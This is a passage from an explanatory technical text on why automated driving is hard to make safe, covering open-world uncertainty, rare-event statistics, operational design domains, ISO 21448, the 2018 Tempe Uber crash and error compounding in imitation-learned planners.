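Larger models are more accurate overall. YOLOv8m has about eight times as many weights as YOLOv8n, and in Mahin and colleagues' tests it scored higher both on clear days (0.67 against 0.60) and at night (0.32 against 0.26). But both models' scores were less than half as high at night as on clear days.

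Large pretrained networks have also reduced the need for labels. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision model with seven billion weights that learns from images without labels. With those weights fixed and a smaller network trained on top to outline objects, the model matched the best published result on a benchmark of general photographs. Such broad training should make unfamiliar inputs rarer, but the benchmark does not test performance in fog, with a new camera or in a new city.

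Calibration has not improved in step with size, at least in the models that might fit into a car. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each with up to ten billion weights, on written questions about driving images, with and without artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens blockage. On 1,117 questions about objects in street scenes, Qwen3.5-9B answered 42.1% correctly with clean images and 29.5% with glare. Its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare, so its confidence did not fall even though it gave about 30% fewer correct answers.

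The effects varied. Glare lowered the accuracy of Alpamayo-1.5, a model Nvidia built for driving, from 50.0% to 45.1% on the same questions, while its calibration error stayed near 20 points. On questions from French driving theory tests, most models' accuracy hardly changed. The models may have coped with the damaged images, or knowledge of traffic rules may have been enough to answer many of the questions. DriveFusionQA, a smaller model, became slightly more accurate on the street scenes under all four disturbances, but its uncertainty score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

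Planners have also improved but still have persistent weaknesses. DrivoR, one of the best on its benchmark in 2026, scored 89.7 after training on the geographic split, higher than DiffusionDrive scored with the easier original split. But the share of scenes in which DrivoR's plan scored zero roughly doubled, from 2.7% with the original split to 5.5%, or about one scene in 18, with the geographic one. The average score doesn't show which scenes those will be.

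## What makes an open environment harder than a closed, specified one?

Engineers have no list of every scene a car will meet on public roads, so they cannot run its software on all of them to find every one in which it fails. Some railways come close to having such a list, because the operator decides what can be on the track.

### From a metro tunnel to a city street

Driverless metro trains run with no staff on board, or with an attendant who looks after the passengers and takes over in an emergency. The operator of a typical line controls nearly everything a train can meet:

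- Tunnels, fences and, on many lines, platform doors keep people and animals off the track.
- Every vehicle on the line belongs to the operator, who knows its length, weight and brakes.
- The rails determine where each train can go.
- The signalling system keeps trains a safe distance apart.
- Nobody alters the track or adds a new type of train without the operator's approval.

The braking proof for a car at 20 m/s assumed that the obstacle does not move towards the car and that nothing else enters the gap between them. On a metro, fences and signals make such assumptions very nearly true. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) rates an obstacle on underground tracks as fairly improbable and adds that running on rails leaves few decisions to make. Controlling the environment this way is expensive. It requires completely new infrastructure and new trains,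 according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

An ordinary main line lacks the metro's fence, so trees fall on the track, cattle stray onto it and cars stall on level crossings. According to the white paper, obstacle detection is mandatory for a driverless train there. The train also has to follow trackside signals, react to unplanned events and cope with the weather, as a driver would. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) describes the move from metros to open main lines as difficult, largely because the problems of perception and safety assurance are fundamentally different.

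Driverless trucks in a fenced mine or container port can operate without rails, so they can stray from their path and meet at any angle. But the site's owner can still train everyone who enters, fit every vehicle with a transmitter and stop all traffic at once.

A motorway has no rails, and thousands of people own the vehicles on it, but it has strict rules about who may enter. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020), Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues believe that engineers can identify a motorway's typical conditions, objects and behaviour with high confidence, but could still overlook extreme weather, or cyclists and pedestrians who are there illegally. Traffic rules make it an offence to walk onto a motorway, but they don't physically stop people the way a fence beside a railway track does.

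Almost anyone may use a city street. Parked vans hide children, a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light, and people settle who goes first with a glance. Ed Olson, who runs the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. No traffic rule forbids it, and the mirrors could scatter a lidar's laser pulses in many directions.

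### What the specification leaves out

In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Bosch engineers Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argue that such streets are hard to describe because an open context has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions. New ones can appear even after the car is on sale.

A list of only the relevant facts would be enough, but which facts are relevant depends on the car. Poddey and colleagues describe a three-way dependence between a system's purpose, its context and its realisation, which is the system engineers actually build. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car with radar. Heat radiation starts to matter when someone fits a sensor that responds to it, even though the road hasn't changed. Changing the car's purpose also changes which facts are relevant. A taxi has to account for how people open doors at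 the kerb, which a car that only follows motorway lanes can ignore. Engineers therefore can't describe the road once and reuse the description for every car.

The purpose is also hard to write down. Poddey and colleagues distinguish between what people have stated and what they meant. For example, a requirement might be to "stop for pedestrians who want to cross". Most people could say what the car should do if they were shown a woman at the kerb talking on her phone. But nobody can go through every possible scene, so the requirement stays abstract, and two engineers may apply it differently to the same woman.

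Each step from the first idea to the finished code simplifies reality and relies on assumptions. If an assumption is false, a car that meets its specification can still be dangerous. Later steps usually cannot repair the flaw, because each team works from the previous team's document. For example, refining a braking rule for stationary obstacles will not make it cover a trailer that rolls back towards the car, so someone has to revise the document that left out that case.

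Tests can hide the same omission. Engineers who think of obstacles as stationary will put only stationary obstacles on the test track, and the car will stop for all of them. Poddey and colleagues consider such misleading evidence worse than no evidence, because it appears to support a false claim. They think only observing real traffic can reveal what nobody thought to put in the model, but it's hard to know whether the observed traffic is representative.

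Safety engineers often use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people want from a system and what its specification contains. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) takes over a definition from 2015, under which the gap exists when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. It draws on earlier work by Simon Burton and colleagues, who named three causes: a complex and unpredictable environment, a complex system that interacts with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from a human to the system. The last of these explains why the gap mattered less in older cars. A brake engineer never had to specify how to behave near a school at closing time, because the driver knew. (Poddey and colleagues use "semantic gap" more narrowly, for what gets lost in wording, and call the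 wider problem the specification gap.)

### Known odds and unlisted outcomes

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. As *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* summarises him, people decide under risk when they know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and under uncertainty when they know only the outcomes. A loaded die involves uncertainty until enough throws reveal the odds, after which it involves risk, as a fair die does from the start.

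A street can also produce outcomes that nobody anticipated. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this ontological uncertainty and separate it from ordinary epistemic uncertainty, where people know what they don't know. In their example, astronomers have only ever seen two planets in their universe. Measuring the planets' shape and mass more accurately improves the predicted orbits. But when a third planet pulls the two off their predicted paths, better measurements of them can't correct the error, because the astronomers' model doesn't include a third planet.

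The distinction affects which remedies can work. To tolerate gaps in knowledge, Gansch and Adee recommend overlapping sensors and networks that estimate their own uncertainty. They doubt that either handles ontological uncertainty well, because designers can only build in what they know. They expect observing cars in use to help more, but their first choice is to avoid the problem where possible, for instance by restricting where the car drives.

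### Many rare events

A single strange event may be too rare to worry about. The total depends on how many kinds there are. Imagine two cities in which an automated car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. In the first city there are 100 types of such situations, each occurring once per million miles. In the second there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. The rates are equal:

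$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{100{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

If all types are equally dangerous, fixing one removes 1% of the risk in the first city and 0.001% in the second. If the developer fixes every type perfectly as soon as a car first meets it, the expected share of the risk that remains after $M$ miles is $e^{-rM}$, where $r$ is the average number of times per mile that a car meets a given type.

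| Miles driven | Risk left in the city with 100 types | Risk left in the city with 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 100 million | practically none | 90% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 37% |

For the first 10,000 miles or so, a developer could hardly tell the two cities apart. After a million miles, the cars would have met about 63 situations they could not handle in the first city and 100 in the second, and the developer would have fixed them all. Driving would then be much safer in the first city but almost as dangerous as before in the second.

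Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned of the second case in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He argued that if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare events together make up a share too large to ignore, developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares severe crashes to the grand prize in the Powerball lottery, which a ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning. A data set of a million tickets has roughly a 0.3% chance of containing a grand prize, the outcome that matters most.

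The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers can fix many types at once. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path might handle 30,000 of the 100,000 types with a single rule. That would remove 30% of the risk, including the risk from objects that nobody has seen on a road. Koopman himself expected that developers could help by generalising from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations.

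General rules of this kind work less well when the danger depends on what a scene means. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross and then drive on. But if the person is a construction worker holding a portable stop sign, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set contains the person, the pole and the sign, but the combination is rare. The number of possible combinations grows very fast as features are added, and a scene with ten features, each with ten possible values, allows ten billion. Koopman also cautions that retraining a network on a situation it got wrong does not always correct the behaviour, whereas the table is based on the assumption that every fix works.

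He doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem through training in the foreseeable future. But no source here has measured how heavy the tail is on real roads. A fleet's own records can give a partial answer.

### Estimating the share not yet seen

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses a similar problem in the study of animals. After recording many animals, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a species not yet on the list? The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of observations, $n$. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual encounters and 400 of them are the only one of their type, then

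$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{400}{10{,}000} = 4\%.$$

About one unusual encounter in 25 should therefore be of a new type. For 400 of the 10,000 encounters in the record, or 4%, none of the other 9,999 is of the same type, so the next encounter should be new to the whole record about as often.

The estimate differs between the two imaginary cities. After a million miles, the fleet in each has had about 100 bad encounters. In the city with 100 types, about 37 of these encounters are the only one of their type, so the estimate is about 37%. In the other city, nearly all of them are the only one of their type, so the estimate is close to 100%. Both estimates match the share of the risk that the table shows as still unseen.

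A low estimate does not guarantee safety. It doesn't show what the unseen types are or how much harm they could do, and it depends on how finely people divide the types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this dependence with data from body-worn motion sensors. They first sorted the recordings into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of situations with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found about the same figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions and took the match as a sign that the method is general. But small data sets with fine categories will tend to give high values in any field, so the match is weak evidence about roads. A developer still faces the same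 choice of categories. If all pedestrians count as one type, the list soon looks complete, although a network may fail on a pedestrian under an umbrella at night.

Developers also tend to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop when it looks good by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer stops. They tested it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions.

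Both the simple estimate and this bound assume that past and future encounters come from the same distribution. If they do, the chance of meeting a new type can only fall as the list grows. On roads, this assumption does not hold for long. Suppose a city admits delivery robots to its pavements the day after the fleet calculates its 4% estimate, and the robots soon feature in 3% of unusual encounters. The chance of meeting a type missing from the record rises to about 7%, and no one could have predicted this from the 10,000 old encounters. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the probability can change arbitrarily from one observation to the next, because past observations then carry no information about future ones.

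Most changes on real roads are slower than that, and developers can correct for some of them. If a fleet was tested mostly on motorways but will work mostly in towns, a developer who knows both proportions can give the town encounters more weight. Li and colleagues prove that their bound still holds under a known difference of this kind, provided that no situation is far rarer in testing than in use. Weighting cannot help with delivery robots if the test data contains none. An update to the car can also make an old record obsolete, since a new sensor changes which types of encounters are difficult.

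### Drawing a boundary around the road

Developers can leave out part of the open world by restricting a driving system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which it is designed to work. The definition in SAE J3016, an industry standard that Marko and colleagues quote, includes limits on the surroundings, the area and the time of day, and features that the road must have or lack. A driverless taxi might operate only in certain mapped districts, at up to 70 km/h and never in snow. The ban on snow excludes every situation that involves snow, including those that nobody has thought of.

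In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Burton, then at Bosch, recommended that developers begin with a restricted set of scenarios that they can handle with high confidence and widen it as they gain experience. He also saw a drawback in too many restrictions. A car that may drive only in good light has to measure the light all the time, and that measurement can fail. Where a human serves as backup, each added limit makes the car hand over control more often, which is itself risky.

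Engineers often describe a domain with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things such as road types, weather and road users, and the relations between them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says ontologies have been successful for both cars and trains, but considers earlier ones incomplete for testing AI systems because they do not account for those systems' statistical nature. Burton worried about vocabularies that grow without end and still miss the property, or combination of properties, that matters.

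An operational design domain is also a much weaker boundary than the metro's fence, which keeps other people out. The domain restricts only the car, so a taxi that stays within its mapped districts on a dry afternoon can still encounter the disco ball. Marko and colleagues go further and argue that every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong in principle, because anything physically possible can happen. Engineers still need such a division, because without it they would have no finite specification to build and test against.

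Someone also has to notice when conditions leave the domain. Pilots and drivers have traditionally done this, by staying on the ground in a storm or slowing down in fog. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to do it alone. It should refuse to start a trip outside its limits and respond safely if conditions change on the way, such as in an unforecast downpour. Even with a rule against driving in heavy rain, the car has to detect the rain and slow down to shorten its braking distance on a wet road.

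Engineers can identify rain as a hazard and build a sensor for it. Koopman and Widen see more difficulty in safety-relevant features that a network never learned to represent. Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The developers had not meant to exclude yellow clothing from the domain, so the car had no such limit to check.

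### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The rolling trailer starts in area 3, because the car would hit it and nobody has thought of it. Once an engineer thinks of it, it moves to area 2. After engineers extend the braking rule to moving obstacles and tests confirm that the car stops in time, the scenario moves to area 1. The disco ball may belong in area 4 if the car would pass it without difficulty. The same scenario can fall into different areas for different cars, because one car's software may handle a trailer that another's does not.

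Developers evaluate and reduce the risk of each scenario in area 2. They cannot do this for area 3, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard instead calls for statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating that risk.

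The areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. In the city with 100,000 types, a developer who moves 1,000 of them out of area 3 does a lot of work but removes only 1% of the risk. In the city with 100 types, moving ten removes 10%.

The standard allows for improvement after release but relies on developers having already found enough of the hazardous scenarios to make the risk acceptable at release. Koopman and Widen argue that this might not be possible with a heavy tail. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, a safety standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, which allows for considerable uncertainty at release. It requires developers to track safety indicators while the cars are in service and to use what they learn to find and reduce new risks.

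## How does a perception or prediction error become a dangerous manoeuvre?

A perception error becomes dangerous when it lasts long enough to use up the car's safety margin, or when a later part of the software makes it worse. Most perception errors never change where a car goes. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image usually finds her in the next, a tenth of a second later, and the car brakes almost as early as it would have without the error.

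### From a missed image to late braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car whose cameras take ten images a second. A detector draws a box around her in each image, and a tracker links the boxes and calculates her velocity from how they move. A prediction module extends her path a few seconds ahead, using her velocity and an assumption about how pedestrians behave. If that path crosses the car's, the planner sets a lower speed and the controller applies the brakes.

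Tracking an object takes time even when it works. Many trackers wait for several matching boxes before they treat an object as real, because single boxes are often false alarms. Measuring velocity also takes time. If each position can be off by 0.2 m, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.1 s apart can be wrong by 4 m/s, nearly three times walking pace. If the positions are a full second apart, the error is at most 0.4 m/s. Software that loses a pedestrian's earlier positions may therefore need most of a second to establish again that she is walking into the road.

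At 20 m/s the car travels 2 m every tenth of a second. The rule in the earlier braking example leaves exactly the 40 m that the car needs in the worst case, so each lost image takes away 2 m of braking distance.

| Images lost | Braking distance left | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | 0 |
| 1 | 38 m | 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) |
| 5 | 30 m | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 10 | 20 m | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
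| 20 | 0 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |

A single lost image has a surprisingly large effect because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Braking 10 m earlier makes up for five lost images but not for ten.

### Errors that repeat from image to image

If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in each image and the misses are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian ten times in a row is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$, so low that no fleet would ever see it happen. Now suppose the network misses one pedestrian in a million in every image because they look unfamiliar, perhaps due to a costume or an unusual posture. The probability of ten misses in a row is then about $10^{-6}$, a hundred trillion times higher. The average miss rate per image rises only from 1% to 1.0001%, so a test that counts misses image by image would not reveal the problem.

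Real misses are closer to the second case. Successive images show the same person in the same clothes, against nearly the same background, through the same dirty lens, and the same network processes all of them. Taking more images helps against random noise but not against a gap in what the network has learned, and adding a second camera that feeds the same network doesn't help much. A lidar responds to shape and distance instead of colour, so it is more likely to detect the person in the costume.

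The miss rate per image is therefore weak evidence of how safe the car is. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* on a 2024 seminar where safety engineers and machine-learning researchers discussed this problem. They describe safety as a property of the whole system, and say that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction. They want engineers to derive the component's performance requirements from what the vehicle has to achieve. For the car above, such a requirement might limit the number of consecutive misses within 60 m of a pedestrian. Deriving these requirements is difficult, and the seminar produced no general method for it.

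### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the system recorded. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

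| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
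| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Along the car's lane |

The system never stopped detecting her for long, and it reported no sensor or system failure. Its predictions failed because of how it used the classifications. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave each object a likely goal based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either, although the software could project their measured movement forward if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

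Whenever the software reclassified an object, it also discarded the object's earlier positions. Over four seconds, the woman walked from the left-turn lanes across the left lane and into the car's lane. The sensors measured her as she crossed, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that had either not moved or was about to travel alongside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency.

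The system then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because of false alarms, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it was designed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It couldn't, so it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

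Removing only the pause would not have helped much. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Most of the time available for braking had passed in the previous four seconds, while the software was predicting the wrong path.

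### What learning contributed

The changing classifications are the part of this crash most like a learned model's error. A person walking a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and networks can give different outputs for nearly identical images.

People chose what the software did with those classifications. If it had kept the woman's past positions, it could have detected that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, however it classified her. The NTSB also found that the situation was foreseeable. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario.

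Uber also removed a backup. Its system switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not decide between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

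The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, and pointed out that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

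Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s² per second. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. However, the new version recognised her as a pedestrian, so the test doesn't show how well it would cope if the classifications kept changing. Uber also said that removing the pause had not increased false hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

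### Planners that copy human drivers

Engineers could find and rewrite the rule that discarded the positions in the Tempe car, but a learned planner may have no such rule. Most learned planners start from imitation learning, in which a network trains on recordings of an expert, usually a human driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to train the network to output what the driver did, given what the driver saw. The result is a policy, a function from what the car senses to what it does next.

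Human drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car half a metre off centre. When a planner trained on these recordings steers slightly wrong, it moves the car towards positions that are rarer in its training data. Its next error is then likely to be larger, which takes the car further off centre. Errors can build up this way because a planner's output helps to determine its next input, unlike the output of a detector, which leaves the next image unchanged.

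Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the expert would meet, and a drive has $T$ steps. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at the beginning costs $T$ steps, one at the next step costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

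$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10 wrong steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

Cars often recover from mistakes. If the policy always gets back on course within five steps, the expected cost in this example is at most about 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the mistake. A car that drifts 10 cm can steer back, but one that has pulled out in front of a lorry may have no safe action left.

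Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train through interaction. Their methods start with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the learned policy, so the training data include situations the policy itself brings about. They tested these methods on a racing game and on Mario Bros. DAgger, a later method from 2011, lets the learned policy act while the expert labels every situation it reaches with the correct action. The network then trains on these corrections as well. If single mistakes are easy to recover from, the guaranteed upper limit on total error grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

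On a public road, this means letting an unfinished policy drive, or asking people what they would have done in a car they were not steering. Developers can instead create the missing situations artificially. Iberraken and Adouane describe how Waymo's developers did this for the planner ChauffeurNet, after finding that plain imitation was not enough for complex situations. The developers added disturbances to the recorded driving, including some that led to simulated collisions, and the network learned to recover from them. This helps with the disturbances the developers thought to add.

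### When the length of the drive matters

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about behaviour cloning. They showed that the length of the drive need not matter at all, provided that the following hold:

- The set of policies that the network can represent includes the expert's own.
- The same policy applies at every step, so each step of a recording tells the network about all the others.
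- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's actual choice a low probability.
- The total cost of a drive has a fixed upper limit $R$, however many steps the drive has.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a developer has a million candidate policies, one of them the expert's, and each chooses from a short list of actions such as "brake" or "keep left". The developer records 10,000 drives and keeps a policy that agrees with the expert at every step of every drive. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in 0.2% of drives has a probability of $0.998^{10{,}000}$, about two in a billion, of passing this test. Even among a million candidates, the chance that any policy this bad survives is only about 0.2%. Whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000 makes no difference to this calculation, because it counts whole drives. In general, for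 an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of recorded drives. If every step can add to the cost, so that $R$ grows with the number of steps, the bound grows linearly instead of quadratically.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's calculation, which starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of recorded drives and show that a suitable loss makes better use of them. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the normalised cost. They still think that imitation is probably unstable in practice and that collecting corrections probably helps, and they say theory fails to explain why because its assumptions are too coarse.

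The simplified argument is hard to apply to a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. A network may output 2.01 degrees where the driver steered 2.00, and so never match the driver exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, for some smooth functions, the average error can fall to around $1/n$ after $n$ examples while the expected share of exactly correct outputs remains zero.

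They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially. In their worst cases, the error in use over $H$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error that a good method achieves on the expert's data. This growth stops when the error in use reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, the factor $1.05^H$ is about 131. If a car's offset from its lane grew at this rate, 1 cm would become 1.3 m in ten seconds at ten steps a second.

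The result holds even though the systems in the proof are stable. They settle down after a disturbance, both when left alone and under the expert's control. But the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to steering. Suppose an offset shrinks by 10% per step if nobody steers. The expert's correction might make it shrink by 60% per step. In a system that responds to steering in the opposite direction, the same correction would make the offset grow by 40% per step. The proof uses pairs of systems like these, and the learner has too little data to tell them apart. Not steering would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

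The theorem applies when a policy is learned only from demonstrations, responds smoothly to the current situation alone, and has either no randomness or the same amount everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues show several ways to avoid the problem. If the system's response to control is known, the learner can be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. Ordinary behaviour cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert acts smoothly and stabilises the system. But they also prove that, for systems that are unstable without control, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

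Carmakers have far more information about how a car responds to steering than the learner is given in this proof, and with many planners, a conventional controller steers the car along the planned trajectory. The exponential result therefore shows what can happen, but does not estimate how fast errors grow in real cars. Knowledge of the car's dynamics helps less with other road users, whose reactions also determine the situations the planner must handle next.

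More complex policies can help too. In a simulation of one of their hard systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Yet doing nothing eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable by itself. Committing to eight actions would also delay a car's reactions in traffic. At ten actions a second and 20 m/s, the car would travel 16 m before it responded to a new image.

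Squared-error training has another weakness, which can appear even on a short drive. If half the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the output with the lowest average squared error lies between the two, and the car drives straight at the obstacle. Policies that can represent several distinct choices avoid this. At junctions, the planner also needs the route as an input, since the image alone does not determine whether to turn. Iberraken and Adouane review a design that gives the network a command such as "turn left" along with the image.

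### Learning the wrong cause

Some models that learn to drive by imitating an expert match the expert almost perfectly in tests but fail to brake when they control the car. If a driver brakes 100 times in a recording of 10,000 images, for several images each time, the driver's action changes only 200 times, once at the beginning and once at the end of each braking. A policy that always repeats the previous action is therefore right in 98% of images. When this policy drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake.

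A network trained on recordings of human driving may learn to repeat the driver's previous action, because that action predicts the next one very well, even though the traffic ahead causes both. Researchers call this causal confusion. A brake light on the dashboard can mislead a network in the same way, since it comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car's speed can also mislead it. In recordings, a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next tenth of a second, so a network that relies on speed may stop at a red light and stay there after it turns green.

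The location cues that Poh and colleagues found also work in training and fail elsewhere, but a car can encounter that failure just by driving down a new street. With causal confusion, the policy's own behaviour breaks the link between the cue and the right action. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the shortcut is right 98% of the time in those too. Removing the misleading input can help, but a planner needs the car's speed. DAgger-style corrections address the problem more directly, because they include situations in which the car is not braking and the expert says to brake.

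This also complicates one remedy for compounding errors, which is to give the policy earlier observations as well as the current one. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues does not apply to such a policy, but the earlier observations also show what the car was just doing.

### Letting the planner drive

Recorded drives are a poor test for any of these problems. SparseDrive's distances from the human driver's path, and the benchmark scores that Poh and colleagues report, come from open-loop tests, in which the planner receives a recorded moment and returns a plan, which the benchmark scores. The next recorded moment is the same whatever the plan was, so a policy that drifts starts again from the middle of the lane every time. A policy that copies the previous action may be given the human driver's action to copy rather than its own.

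In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each plan and computes what the car would see next. Bench2Drive, a benchmark from 2024, does this on 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Each route contains a difficult situation, such as another car cutting in. A planner succeeds if it reaches the end in time without a traffic violation. UniAD, an end-to-end planner from 2023, succeeded on about 16% of the routes. Two planners from 2025, ORION and SimLingo, build on vision-language models, which process both images and text. ORION succeeded on about 55% of the routes and SimLingo on about 67%.

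These percentages are not crash rates, because the routes pack in difficult situations that a real car might meet once in many miles, and a planner can also fail by running out of time. Simulated images differ from those of real cameras, so a planner may do better or worse on a real road. Still, 2025 planners often failed in simulation, in situations that the benchmark's designers had listed in advance.

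### When a guarantee survives a learned sensor

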